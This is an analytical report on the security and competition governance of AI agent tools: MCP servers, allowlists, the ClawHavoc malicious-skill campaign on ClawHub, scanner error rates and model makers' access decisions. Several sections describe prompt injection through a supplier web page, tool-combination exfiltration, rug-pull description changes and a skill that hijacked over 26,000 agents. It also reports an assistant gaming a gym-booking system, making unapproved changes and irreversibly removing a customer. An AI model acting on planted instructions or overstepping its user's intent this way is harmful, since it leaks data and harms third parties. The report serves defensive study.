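Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a tool that turns harmful after its users have accepted it. With MCP, this doesn't require new code. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server sends the agent a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to decide which tool to call and how. The server's operator can therefore change an agent's behaviour by rewording a description.

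How much protection the employer has depends on what its list records:

| What the entry records | What can change without a new approval | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Everything except the name | Very little |
| Web address | The code, the tools and their descriptions | Little, until the address moves |
| Publisher | Any product or version from that publisher | An edit for each new publisher or signing key |
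| Exact version | Outside services that the tool contacts | A review of each release |
| Hash of the files | Outside services that the tool contacts | A new hash for every patch |

Recording an exact version, known as version pinning, works well for a server that runs on the company's own computers, because employees keep the version the reviewer examined until someone approves another. Without pinning, the command that starts the server may fetch the newest release. A hash adds some protection if someone alters the files without changing the version number.

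Pinning also preserves old flaws. The maker of one widely used browser-automation server fixed a flaw in its file-upload tool about two weeks after researchers reported it. Any company that had pinned the earlier version would have kept the flaw until someone reviewed the new version. A sensible compromise is to pin by default and review security fixes faster, but this needs the dedicated staff that Sedgewick and colleagues said whitelists require.

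Pinning offers little protection when a server runs on someone else's computers. The employer could still keep a hash of the tool descriptions and suspend the server whenever they change. This would catch a reworded description but not a change to the code that leaves the description the same.

An approved web address can also go out of date. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 MCP servers on the public internet, and 41.6% of them had disappeared about 72 hours later. A company's chosen suppliers should be much more stable, since Padilla counted any server he could find and many may have been experiments. Outdated approvals are most dangerous on hosting services that give every customer an address under one shared domain. If a service lets a stranger claim an abandoned address, the stranger also gets its approval. A rule that permits the whole shared domain admits everyone who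 rents space there.

### Safe one by one, unsafe together

Suppose a company wants its agent to summarise contracts and send finished reports to clients. It considers two tools. One reads files on an employee's computer, and its reviewer approves it because it can't send data. The other uploads documents to websites, and its reviewer approves it because it can't open files and sends only what the agent gives it.

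An employee then asks the agent to look up a supplier's delivery terms. The supplier's web page contains planted text instructing the agent to fetch the payroll file and upload it to a specified address. If the agent mistakes this text for a legitimate instruction, it reads the file with one approved tool and uploads it with the other. Both tools work as their reviewers expected, and neither could have leaked the payroll by itself.

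Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for combinations like this in 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Their scanner finds the code behind each tool. A language model then identifies what the tool takes in and what it can affect, and assesses whether the first tool in every pair on a server could pass something to the second or set up the conditions for it. Fixed rules keep only the sequences that begin with input an outsider could influence and end in an action that could do harm. The model drafts an attack for each of these. The scanner also looks for flaws in single tools.

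The scanner produced 27,123 reports, and 8,422 of them, or 31%, involved more than one tool. These reports were unconfirmed, so the researchers took a random sample of 100 servers and tested all 150 reports about them in a sandbox. They confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about combinations, or 124 in total. Some of the other attacks failed only because the researchers didn't have a login or storage service that the attack needed.

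Zha and colleagues then repeated the 19 confirmed combination attacks using only the last tool in each sequence, and none of them worked. A reviewer who tested only that tool would have missed the danger. Three existing scanners, including ones from Tencent and Cisco, reported no combinations on the same 100 servers, because as configured they examined each tool separately. A company could get a clean result from one of these scanners and approve a server whose tools are unsafe together.

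The sample isn't good enough to conclude from its 83% confirmation rate that the 27,123 reports include more than 22,000 real flaws. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all the combination reports but none of those in the sample. The scanner also missed real flaws. A looser version found 44 more on the same 100 servers, although it produced 519 reports instead of 150.

This study and the one by Huang and colleagues both assume that the attacker can get the tools to run with harmful inputs, and they test what happens next. Neither measures how often an agent would fall for such an attack. The risk to a company also depends on how well its model resists prompt injection, which varied seventeenfold between models in the Gray Swan contest.

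One confirmed combination, similar to the payroll example, involved the browser-automation server whose maker later repaired the upload tool. An agent could open an attacker's website, click its button for choosing a file, and upload a private file from the computer. The maker first replied that this was outside the scope of its security policy. That answer was defensible because each tool did something ordinary, but it suggests that a company can't count on toolmakers to take responsibility for combinations of tools.

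The company's own list makes the problem bigger because agents can combine tools from different servers. Zha and colleagues studied only combinations within a single server. The average server in their collection had about nine tools, and nine tools make 72 ordered pairs. A company that approves ten servers of that size has 90 tools and 8,010 ordered pairs, of which only 720 are within a single server. Most pairs are harmless, but no security team will check thousands of them by hand.

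Rules about kinds of action are more practical. The company could limit the file reader to one project folder. It could also let the uploader send only to clients' addresses once the agent has opened a confidential file, or require the employee to confirm each upload. These runtime controls would stop the payroll theft whichever two tools the agent used. But an employee who sees too many confirmation requests will start to approve them without reading.

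Such controls also need careful programming. An MCP server for handling files once checked whether a folder was permitted by comparing only the beginning of its path, so an employer that had permitted a folder called "reports" would also have given agents access to a neighbouring one called "reports-private".

### An approved agent can still do the wrong thing

Official guidance on agents emphasises runtime controls. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) cyber security centre and other agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. It recommends starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing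 agentic AI systems*.

Approving tools is only a small part of what ASD recommends. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists eight of ASD's measures, and only one, checking outside tools and integrations before use, concerns which tools to allow. The others include giving an agent the fewest permissions its task requires, having a person approve sensitive actions, logging what the agent does and isolating it from other systems. In July, ASD (2026) warned that the danger comes from a combination of autonomy, tool access and privileges. An employer can carefully vet every tool on its list and still create this combination.

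An agent can do harm without an attacker's involvement. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. ASD (2026) classes the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that its user didn't intend. A list of approved tools would presumably have included the gym's system, so it wouldn't have prevented the harm. Approving the assistant's maker beforehand wouldn't have helped either, because the assistant was carrying out its user's request.

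### When an employer's list affects competition

An employer's allowlist normally does little to restrict competition, because a toolmaker that one company turns down can sell to others. The employer is a customer choosing among suppliers, and it loses useful work if it refuses a good tool. It therefore seems reasonable to let employers decide without publishing criteria or offering outsiders a formal appeal. It would be much harder to justify giving a dominant app store the same freedom.

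Even so, the method of listing can favour large suppliers. Under a publisher rule, one approval covers everything a big software company sells now or later, while a three-person company has to persuade someone to add it. No employer intends this, and the effect is small if employers make different choices from one another.

An allowlist has a larger effect on competition when many employers use the same one. Few companies have enough staff to review every tool and every update, so a ready-made list from the supplier of their agent will be attractive. Makers of AI assistants already keep their own directories of tools. If thousands of companies accept the supplier's defaults, a tool that the supplier leaves out loses all of those customers. The supplier may also sell a competing tool.

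ASD included Microsoft's recommended block list in Level 2, which made one software company's judgment part of a standard that Australian government departments have to meet. ASD had a good security reason to adopt the list, and there is no sign that Microsoft has used it against competitors. A similar standard for agent tools would need more care, because the company that wrote the list might be deciding which of its rivals' tools a whole government could use.

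An employer can also extend its list to people who aren't its staff. A large retailer might require its suppliers to use only certain agents when they connect to its ordering system. For a supplier that depends on the retailer, this is close to a platform's rule, so the retailer should have to publish its criteria and give reasons when it refuses an agent.

Shared lists are useful because one competent review can serve a thousand companies that would otherwise do a poor one or none. They threaten competition much less if each employer can easily add a tool that the supplier left out and give it the same permissions and runtime controls as the supplier's own tools.

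## ClawHub: screening an open marketplace for agent skills

ClawHub is the main marketplace for skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), anyone could publish there in early 2026 with a text file and an account more than a week old. Criminals soon uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, and ClawHub responded with automated scanners. These catch many attacks but also flag a great many harmless skills.

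### The ClawHavoc campaign

A skill's written instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent follows them with whatever access its user has, which may include private files and the ability to run commands. The attackers behind the ClawHavoc campaign could therefore reach users without breaking into OpenClaw, simply by publishing something people wanted to install, such as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos.

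The instructions in these skills listed another piece of software as a prerequisite. On Windows, SC Media reports, this was a program in a password-protected ZIP file that recorded what the user typed. Attackers use such passwords to stop malware scanners from inspecting the contents. On a Mac, the user pasted in a command that led to the installation of Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Li and colleagues list browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers among the targets.

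The attackers also gave their skills names like those of popular ones and inflated the download counts and ratings. Users had little else to judge a skill by, because ClawHub didn't verify who its publishers were.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals for malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026 range from 76 to 1,184. Koi, the security company that discovered the campaign, gave two of these totals in *ClawHavoc* (2026), which it updated two weeks after publication. Antiy, a Chinese security company, included skills that were no longer on ClawHub in the count it gave in its own report, also titled *ClawHavoc*. *Technical Report*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) for the security company Snyk, counted only skills they had confirmed by hand to be malicious.

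| Source | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then listed |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 5 February | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand in a historical copy of ClawHub |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Every malicious skill known to have appeared there |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Running total as the marketplace passed 10,700 skills |

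Antiy's total is probably higher than Koi's later one because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had the lowest total partly because they ran out of time to check all 534 skills in which their automated scan found critical problems.

The numbers also changed from day to day. By 2 February, the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from an account called hightower6eu and judged them all malicious. Three days later, Antiy's count for the most active account had reached 677.

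These totals overlap, so adding them would count many skills twice. Koi's figures give a better idea of the malicious share of the marketplace, which was about 12% on 1 February and 8% on 16 February. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills left after ClawHub's removals would wrongly suggest a share of a third.

According to Li and colleagues, twelve accounts published all 1,184 skills, and one account published more than half of them. ClawHub could have slowed the campaign considerably by limiting how many skills a new account could publish in a week, and few honest developers would have noticed the limit.

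### Three scanners and one verdict

ClawHub soon grew too large for people to review every skill by hand. It opened in January with fewer than 2,000 skills, and by April Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) could examine nearly 50,000. After the February attacks, ClawHub added VirusTotal and an AI review called ClawScan, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the new checks had not blocked.

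*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as it stood at the end of May. The first scanner, VirusTotal, compares a skill's files with the records of about 70 antivirus engines and with lists of dangerous web addresses. This works well for known malware but is little help in detecting harmful instructions written in plain English. The second scanner uses fixed rules to search the text and code for patterns such as exposed passwords or commands that delete files. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, combines rules with a language model that reads the instructions. It looks for skills that request more access than they need or do things that aren't in their descriptions.

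ClawScan then gives the results and information about the skill's origin to another language model, which classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues studied, ClawScan rated 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. A suspicious rating means that users should look more closely before trusting the skill, not that anyone has found an attack.

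The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills scanned.

Much of this disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged almost half of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 8% and the fixed rules flagged 7%. SkillSpector produced 91% of the cases where only one scanner flagged a skill. Even after allowing for these different rates, the scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

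Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different dangers. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious skills, and VirusTotal flagged 13%. If this explanation is right, a marketplace that blocks only the skills flagged by two scanners would miss malicious skills that only one detects. The published figures imply that at most 34 of the 206 skills had flags from more than one scanner, and 50 had none.

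The researchers all work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were studying their own employers' products. They published the data and acknowledge that ClawScan's verdicts are automated and may be wrong. But ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it issues a verdict, so its verdicts can't establish which scanner was right, and some of the disagreement could simply be error.

### How often scanners are wrong

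In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on skills already labeled malicious or harmless. The abstract gives a total of 1,147 skills, but the detailed results add up to 1,477, with 886 malicious and 591 harmless. Researchers had written most of the malicious skills as test cases. Yang and colleagues manually checked the labels of those that came from real marketplaces.

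Four of the detectors use a language model, and Yang and colleagues tried each with three models. For these four, the table shows the combination with the best overall score.

| Detector | Marketplace that uses it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
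| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Of the detectors that marketplaces use, Cisco's had the best overall score. The independent skill-vetter scored higher because it wrongly flagged only about a third as many harmless skills, though it missed slightly more malicious ones.

Results depended heavily on the language model. When Yang and colleagues switched skill-vetter from the open model Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, the share of harmless skills that it flagged rose from 6.3% to 30.8%, but it caught barely more of the malicious ones. A marketplace that changed its model could therefore start rejecting about five times as many harmless skills.

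A detector could change its verdict on the same skill even when it used the same model. In three runs on a set of skills from real marketplaces, Tencent's detector gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of the skills and SkillSpector on 57%. The set was unusually hard, since all its harmless skills had once been labeled malicious. Still, an honest developer or an attacker could fail a scan and then pass without changing the skill.

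### Why they make these mistakes

Most false alarms happen because a detector flags a sensitive action without checking its purpose. More than a third of the false findings that Yang and colleagues examined involved passwords, keys or local settings. One skill, which makes phone calls for its user, sent a key back to the service that had issued it. This is an ordinary way to log in, but the detector flagged it as theft.

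Wording also causes false alarms. One skill instructed the agent not to ask the user for permission before starting the third phase of a task, and a detector flagged it as an attempt to get around security. Other detectors flagged skills because the code was careless or because they couldn't read all of it.

Fixed rules miss attacks because an attacker can avoid the suspicious wording. For example, a skill for analysing lost bitcoins told users to visit a page, copy a script and paste it into the terminal. The skill itself contained no dangerous command for a rule to match.

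Detectors that use language models often find the malicious part of a skill but still let it through. This happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models. In 92 of these, skill-vetter passed the skill on the grounds that it contained no harmful code itself, even though its instructions sent the user elsewhere to get some. In 39 cases, the instructions exceeded the input limit of Cisco's detector, so its model never received them.

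Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these causes. In one test with GPT-5.4, the revised version flagged about 9 of 150 harmless skills, down from 66, and missed about 6 of 150 malicious ones, down from 11. Marketplaces can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, at least for some models and attacks.

### When almost every skill is harmless

A detector that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. An earlier survey cited by Yang and colleagues found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a marketplace ran Cisco's detector on all 98,380 skills and its error rates were the same as in the test.

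The detector would catch 95.1% of the 157 malicious skills, or about 149, and miss 8. It would also flag 17.8% of the 98,223 harmless ones, or about 17,500, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right. With skill-vetter, the marketplace would catch about 146 malicious skills and flag some 6,200 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 43 would be right. For half the flags to be right, a detector that caught 149 malicious skills could flag only about 0.15% of the harmless ones.

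The same detector would have been far more useful during ClawHavoc. Of the 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit, it would have flagged about 324 of the 341 malicious ones and about 450 harmless ones, so roughly 4 in 10 flags would have been correct. A strict scanner may therefore make sense during an attack but be too strict a few months later.

These figures are only illustrative because the error rates come from curated test sets. The true number of malicious skills is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious; they judged the others harmless, risky but not malicious, or too unclear to classify. With 95, only about 1 in 195 of the Cisco detector's flags would be correct. But the original survey may have missed some malicious skills, which would raise that proportion.

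Evidence from ClawHub suggests that the calculation doesn't exaggerate the false alarms. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on roughly 84,500 skills, and it advised against installing 45.8% of them. In the test, it had wrongly flagged at most 22% of harmless skills. Either ClawHub has far more malicious skills than anyone has found, or SkillSpector raises false alarms more often on the live marketplace than it did in the test.

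The rate of missed attacks may also be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues tested skill-vetter on a separate set of attacks not used in their analysis. With Qwen3.6, the model it had performed best with in the main test, it missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, and the improved instructions didn't help.

### The cost to small developers

How much a false alarm harms a developer depends on whether the marketplace blocks the skill or only warns users, who can then still choose to install it. But if more than a third of all skills carry warnings, users may start to ignore them, which helps attackers, or may install only skills from names they recognise. A "suspicious" label probably hurts an unknown developer much more than a well-known company.

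A flag can still be useful when it comes with a reason. ClawScan called a skill for controlling Roku televisions suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill was genuine, but it didn't properly disclose that it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram. A developer who learns this can fix the description or add access controls, but wouldn't know what to change from a score alone.

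Human review would protect developers from many mistakes, but it is expensive at this scale. Spending ten minutes on each of the 17,500 false alarms in the example would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half for one full-time employee. A large company could easily afford this, as Apple's human review of apps suggests, but it is a lot for an open-source project.

A cheaper second check might remove most of the false alarms first. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, comparing each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious, and each check cost about one cent. Two researchers then looked at 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless.

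This method needs a public project to examine, so Holzbauer and colleagues left out ClawHub, where developers upload skills directly. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The researchers' overall score for each case depended partly on the project's age and popularity, which would count against an honest newcomer. A marketplace could use such a check to clear skills that a scanner had flagged, but it would be unfair to reject a skill merely because it lacked an established project.

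### Attacks that a scan can't see

Some attacks succeed because the skill is harmless when the scanner reads it. Li and colleagues describe one that security researchers carried out in June 2026. Their skill contained nothing malicious, and every scanner they tried cleared it, but it told the agent to consult a web page the researchers controlled. Once enough people had installed the skill, the researchers put new instructions on the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. In a wider search, the same group found 17,822 published skills that depended on outside instructions with no assurance that these would stay the same.

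Removing a skill from a marketplace may not help people who already have it. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, was installed more than 1.7 million times. The companies hosting it took it down within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained on other sites and on users' computers. Google can remotely disable a malicious Chrome extension, but the standard for agent skills has no comparable way to disable a skill.

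*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) proposes running suspicious skills in a sandbox and recording what they do. A record of a skill sending away a password is much better evidence than a scanner's warning, so this could spare many honest developers from false alarms. But the sandbox runs only skills that earlier checks have flagged, so it can't catch what those checks miss. It would also have detected nothing wrong with the June skill until the web page changed, and testing skills one at a time can miss dangerous combinations, as it does with an employer's tools. Runtime controls on the agent would still limit the damage in such cases.

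### Comparing the MCP registries

Registries that list MCP servers have many of the same problems. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context*, examined four registries that act as indexes for servers whose code is mostly on GitHub. They looked for exploitable flaws, such as a tool that runs any text the agent gives it as code. They also looked for listings that a stranger could take over by registering the developer's old GitHub username, which had become available when the developer deleted or renamed the account.

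| Registry | Servers with an exploitable flaw | Share of servers analysed | Listings open to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 377 | 4.4% | 209 |
| Pulse MCP | 157 | 4.2% | 2 |
| MCP Market | 148 | 2.4% | 145 |
| MCP Store | 151 | 1.2% | 160 |

These are rates of vulnerable servers, so they can't be compared directly with the counts of malicious skills on ClawHub. Most of the flaws are probably honest mistakes. Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37, but they didn't estimate how many flaws their tool had missed. The data are from mid-2025.

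The other results cast doubt on Li and Gao's suggestion that MCP Store's low rate reflects better vetting. MCP Store had the most listings without any instructions, at 10%, and the second most that a stranger could take over. Pulse MCP had almost no listings that a stranger could take over, but nearly the highest share of flawed servers. The registries may instead attract different developers, and a user who chose one by a single safety figure could easily choose badly.

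A registry's refusal also matters less when developers can list elsewhere. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 368,754 listings on 17 marketplaces but only 124,267 different servers, so the average server appeared about three times. Access to other marketplaces protects honest developers whom one registry wrongly rejects, but it also lets malicious developers try again after a rejection.

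Users usually have alternatives too. Tang and colleagues found at least one comparable tool for 98.5% of the tools they classified, and security alerts were often concentrated in only some of the alternatives. A registry could therefore point users to a safer tool without removing the riskier one. But nearly a quarter of the functions they identified had only one tool. If a registry wrongly blocks the only tool for a function, users may have no replacement.

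## AI assistants that choose which tools and clients to admit

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often have to ask others for access, because an assistant can't do many tasks if phones, shops and messaging services block it. But they also refuse access to others. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which outside tools to list inside their assistants, and all three companies set terms for outside programs that use their models.

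### Getting listed in ChatGPT or Claude

Apps in ChatGPT run inside the conversation. For example, a user can ask for a song and hear it through Spotify without opening Spotify's own app, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, the full opinion on AI agents from France's Autorité de la concurrence. OpenAI started with partners such as Booking.com, Canva and Zillow, according to ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*. OpenAI later let other developers submit apps for its review.

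A refusal from Anthropic is hard to contest, because a developer can meet every published standard for its connectors directory and still be turned down, with nothing left to correct.

The consequences are milder than in an app store because Claude's users can still add an unlisted connector themselves. Anthropic could also test whether review works by comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed connectors leak data or take actions users didn't want, since both run in the same assistant. Users who add their own connectors may be more technical or take more risks, but the comparison would still be informative.

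Developers also benefit from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because they can build one server and offer it to many assistants. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active MCP servers at the end of 2025. Around the same time, it moved the standard to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic still controls its own directory, but it no longer controls the standard alone.

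A listed service may not be used. One respondent told the Autorité de la concurrence that users still have to name the app they want, so the assistant doesn't choose between Spotify and a competitor. But when a shopper asks the assistant for a pair of headphones, it picks which shops and offers to show, so an eligible shop may never appear.

Admission rules for shops also depend on the protocol. OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payment company Stripe and published it as open source, but a shop must apply to join the programme and then send in its catalogue regularly. The code for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is also public, and a shop doesn't have to apply before declaring itself ready. It lists the services and payment methods it supports in a file on its own website, though the assistant may still recommend a different shop.

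### Refusing outside programs

Developers who build on someone else's model can lose access to it much more abruptly. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding agent used Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

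That is a commercial reason, unrelated to malware or fraud. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that Anthropic had another commercial interest, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

Anthropic's later decisions fit the stated reason better. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI itself, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to help train and test its own model. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, even though Cursor competes directly with Claude Code and had a similar market share. Anthropic's main concern seems to have been companies that make competing models.

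Even so, Windsurf lost its supply over a purchase that OpenAI hadn't completed. Anthropic could have protected itself with less damage by promising to supply Windsurf until the sale closed and forbidding it to pass Claude's outputs to OpenAI in the meantime.

Anthropic's terms would allow it to go further, because they forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. That could cover almost any coding, legal or financial app that resembles one of its own. The terms Brookings quotes from OpenAI and Google are narrower, though Brookings argues that their policies are similar. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google forbids using its services for that purpose. A startup that sells a coding app built on Gemini isn't developing a model, so those clauses alone wouldn't justify cutting it off.

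In January 2026, Anthropic also acted against the use of Claude by "third-party harnesses", which a VentureBeat headline cited by Ramzanali and Rajan called unauthorised. A harness is the program that gives a model tools and carries out its requests. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness. Google has likewise limited outside use of Antigravity, its coding product.

Cost is a plausible reason for limits like these. Individuals usually pay a fixed monthly fee for an assistant, while developers who connect their own programs pay for each token. The Autorité de la concurrence cites research finding that agentic tasks can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones, and an estimate that a complex task organised by an agent costs $1.20 on average in 2026. At that rate, a subscriber paying $100 a month would cost the provider more than the fee after 84 tasks, or fewer than three a day.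 A program that keeps agents working all night could easily exceed that number.

But the cost depends on how many tokens subscribers use, regardless of who wrote the program they use. A model maker could put the same cap on its own program and everyone else's, or charge heavy users by the token. Anthropic has charged its business subscribers for usage since April 2026. If a company allows heavy use through its own program but forbids the same use through a competitor's, it needs another reason, such as fraud or outside programs that mishandle passwords. It should be able to support that reason with figures from its own records.

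Such limits are less severe than the Windsurf cut-off as long as developers can still buy access by the token. But they may steer customers towards the model maker's own program if it is the only one that comes with the cheaper fixed price.

Developers can also lose access to a model against its maker's wishes. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. The Autorité de la concurrence considers developers most dependent when they rent a model through a programming interface, because the supplier controls the model's quality, updates and price. A developer that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is more independent but may fall behind competitors that use the best closed models.

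### How concentrated the market is

The French authority opened its inquiry in January 2026 on its own initiative and received about 40 responses to its public consultation. Its opinion, number 26-A-05, aims to identify risks and recommend ways to reduce them, and doesn't decide whether any company has broken competition law.

Its best-known figure, a combined share of more than 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, refers to the worldwide market in May 2026. The authority took the figure from a French news site, which cited the market research company Sensor Tower. The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) explains that Sensor Tower measured shares of monthly users of AI assistants. The individual shares in the table come from Nolan's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026).

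The table also shows shares of business spending on access to AI models. Ramzanali and Rajan take these figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

| Company | Share of assistants' monthly users, end of May 2026 | Share of business spending on access to models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46.4% | 27% |
| Google | 27.7% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 10.3% | 40% |
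| All three | 84.4% | 88% |

The same three companies lead in users and in business spending, but Anthropic has the fewest users of the three and receives the most business spending. For a developer who wants to reach the public, exclusion from ChatGPT would therefore do the most harm, while a developer of coding tools may depend more on Claude.

The 84% is weak evidence about agents that take actions, because the authority defines "AI agent" broadly enough to include assistants that only answer questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as much as someone whose agent manages a company's files. Many people also use several assistants, so the shares overstate how much they depend on any one company.

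The leaders' positions change quickly. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in May 2026, and OpenAI's share of business spending has fallen from about half at the end of 2023. Much of what OpenAI lost went to Google and Anthropic. Competition among the three seems real, but it has not yet given developers many more suppliers.

### What the French authority recommends

The Autorité de la concurrence thinks some agents are becoming platforms through which people reach other companies' services without leaving the assistant. An assistant's maker could then favour its own services, impose conditions on others, or let advertising and partnerships influence the answers. Because an assistant often gives a single answer, websites it leaves out may lose visitors they would have got from a page of search results.

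Several online retailers objected to the word "platform" because the shop still deals with the customer directly. Agents also account for less than 5% of traffic to French shopping sites so far, although that share could reach almost 25% by 2030.

Respondents were more worried about how a new assistant reaches users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, and Microsoft can put Copilot in Word. Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp is the most extreme example. Even when an outside assistant can connect to such products, it may get less access to their data and functions than the built-in one.

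Switching assistants has become slightly easier. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that lets people import what another assistant has learned about them, and Google later offered something similar in France. With both, the user copies a prompt into the old assistant and pastes its answer into the new one. The old assistant's maker could therefore block the transfer by instructing its model to refuse.

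The authority makes six recommendations:

1. Governments should fully apply existing law before writing more. If agents need special measures, guidelines and consultation should come first, and any new legislation should be European.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' investments in competing agent makers, users' real freedom to choose an agent, and the factors that determine which services agents recommend.
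3. The European Commission should consider bringing marketplaces that distribute AI models under the DMA. Agent and model developers should get fair and non-discriminatory visibility there.
4. Public authorities should help users compare agents, test the agents themselves and coordinate their work.
5. Companies should make it easier for outside agents to work with their services, with complete and current documentation, and let users take their data to another agent.
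6. Standards for agent shopping should come from an open process that no dominant company controls.

These recommendations would do more for an assistant that wants access to another company's product than for a toolmaker that an assistant has refused. The second comes closest to helping the toolmaker, because it covers how agents select and rank services. But none of the six specifically asks OpenAI or Anthropic to give reasons for rejecting an app or to provide an independent appeal. Companies could easily do both without having to list tools they consider unsafe.

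### Neutrality rules and the case against them

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law modelled on net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic equally. The law would bar model makers from unreasonably discriminating in price, speed or quality between customers in similar situations, or unreasonably favouring their own apps over outside customers. Model makers could still refuse to serve criminals or slow down spammers.

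Including speed and quality is sensible because a model maker could quietly slow a competitor's requests, and the competitor might never find out why its product had got worse. A model maker may also be tempted to favor customers it has invested in. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, whose legal software uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would gain by treating Harvey better than other legal startups. This isn't evidence that it has done so.

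Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) also argue, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, that model makers shouldn't use their customers' data to build copycat products. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that agents could concentrate power over democracy, as well as markets, in a few companies.

ICLE thinks regulators are too quick to assume that AI will repeat the history of search engines and social networks. A social network becomes more useful as friends join, but a person gains little when a stranger starts using the same assistant. The French authority agrees that agents seem to lack this direct effect, but it expects a large user base to attract developers and advertisers. ICLE adds that large companies' existing data hasn't given them a decisive advantage, and that investors keep funding new entrants. OpenAI and Anthropic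 grew while competing with much larger companies. Rules written now could therefore discourage companies from experimenting with their products, while protecting against a monopoly that never forms.

This is good evidence that a well-funded newcomer can challenge Google, but weaker evidence that a startup such as Windsurf can, because it needs a model from one of the companies it competes with. Ramzanali and Rajan also argue that even a short period of dominance can do lasting damage, because small early advantages grow quickly when technology changes fast and can become durable market control.

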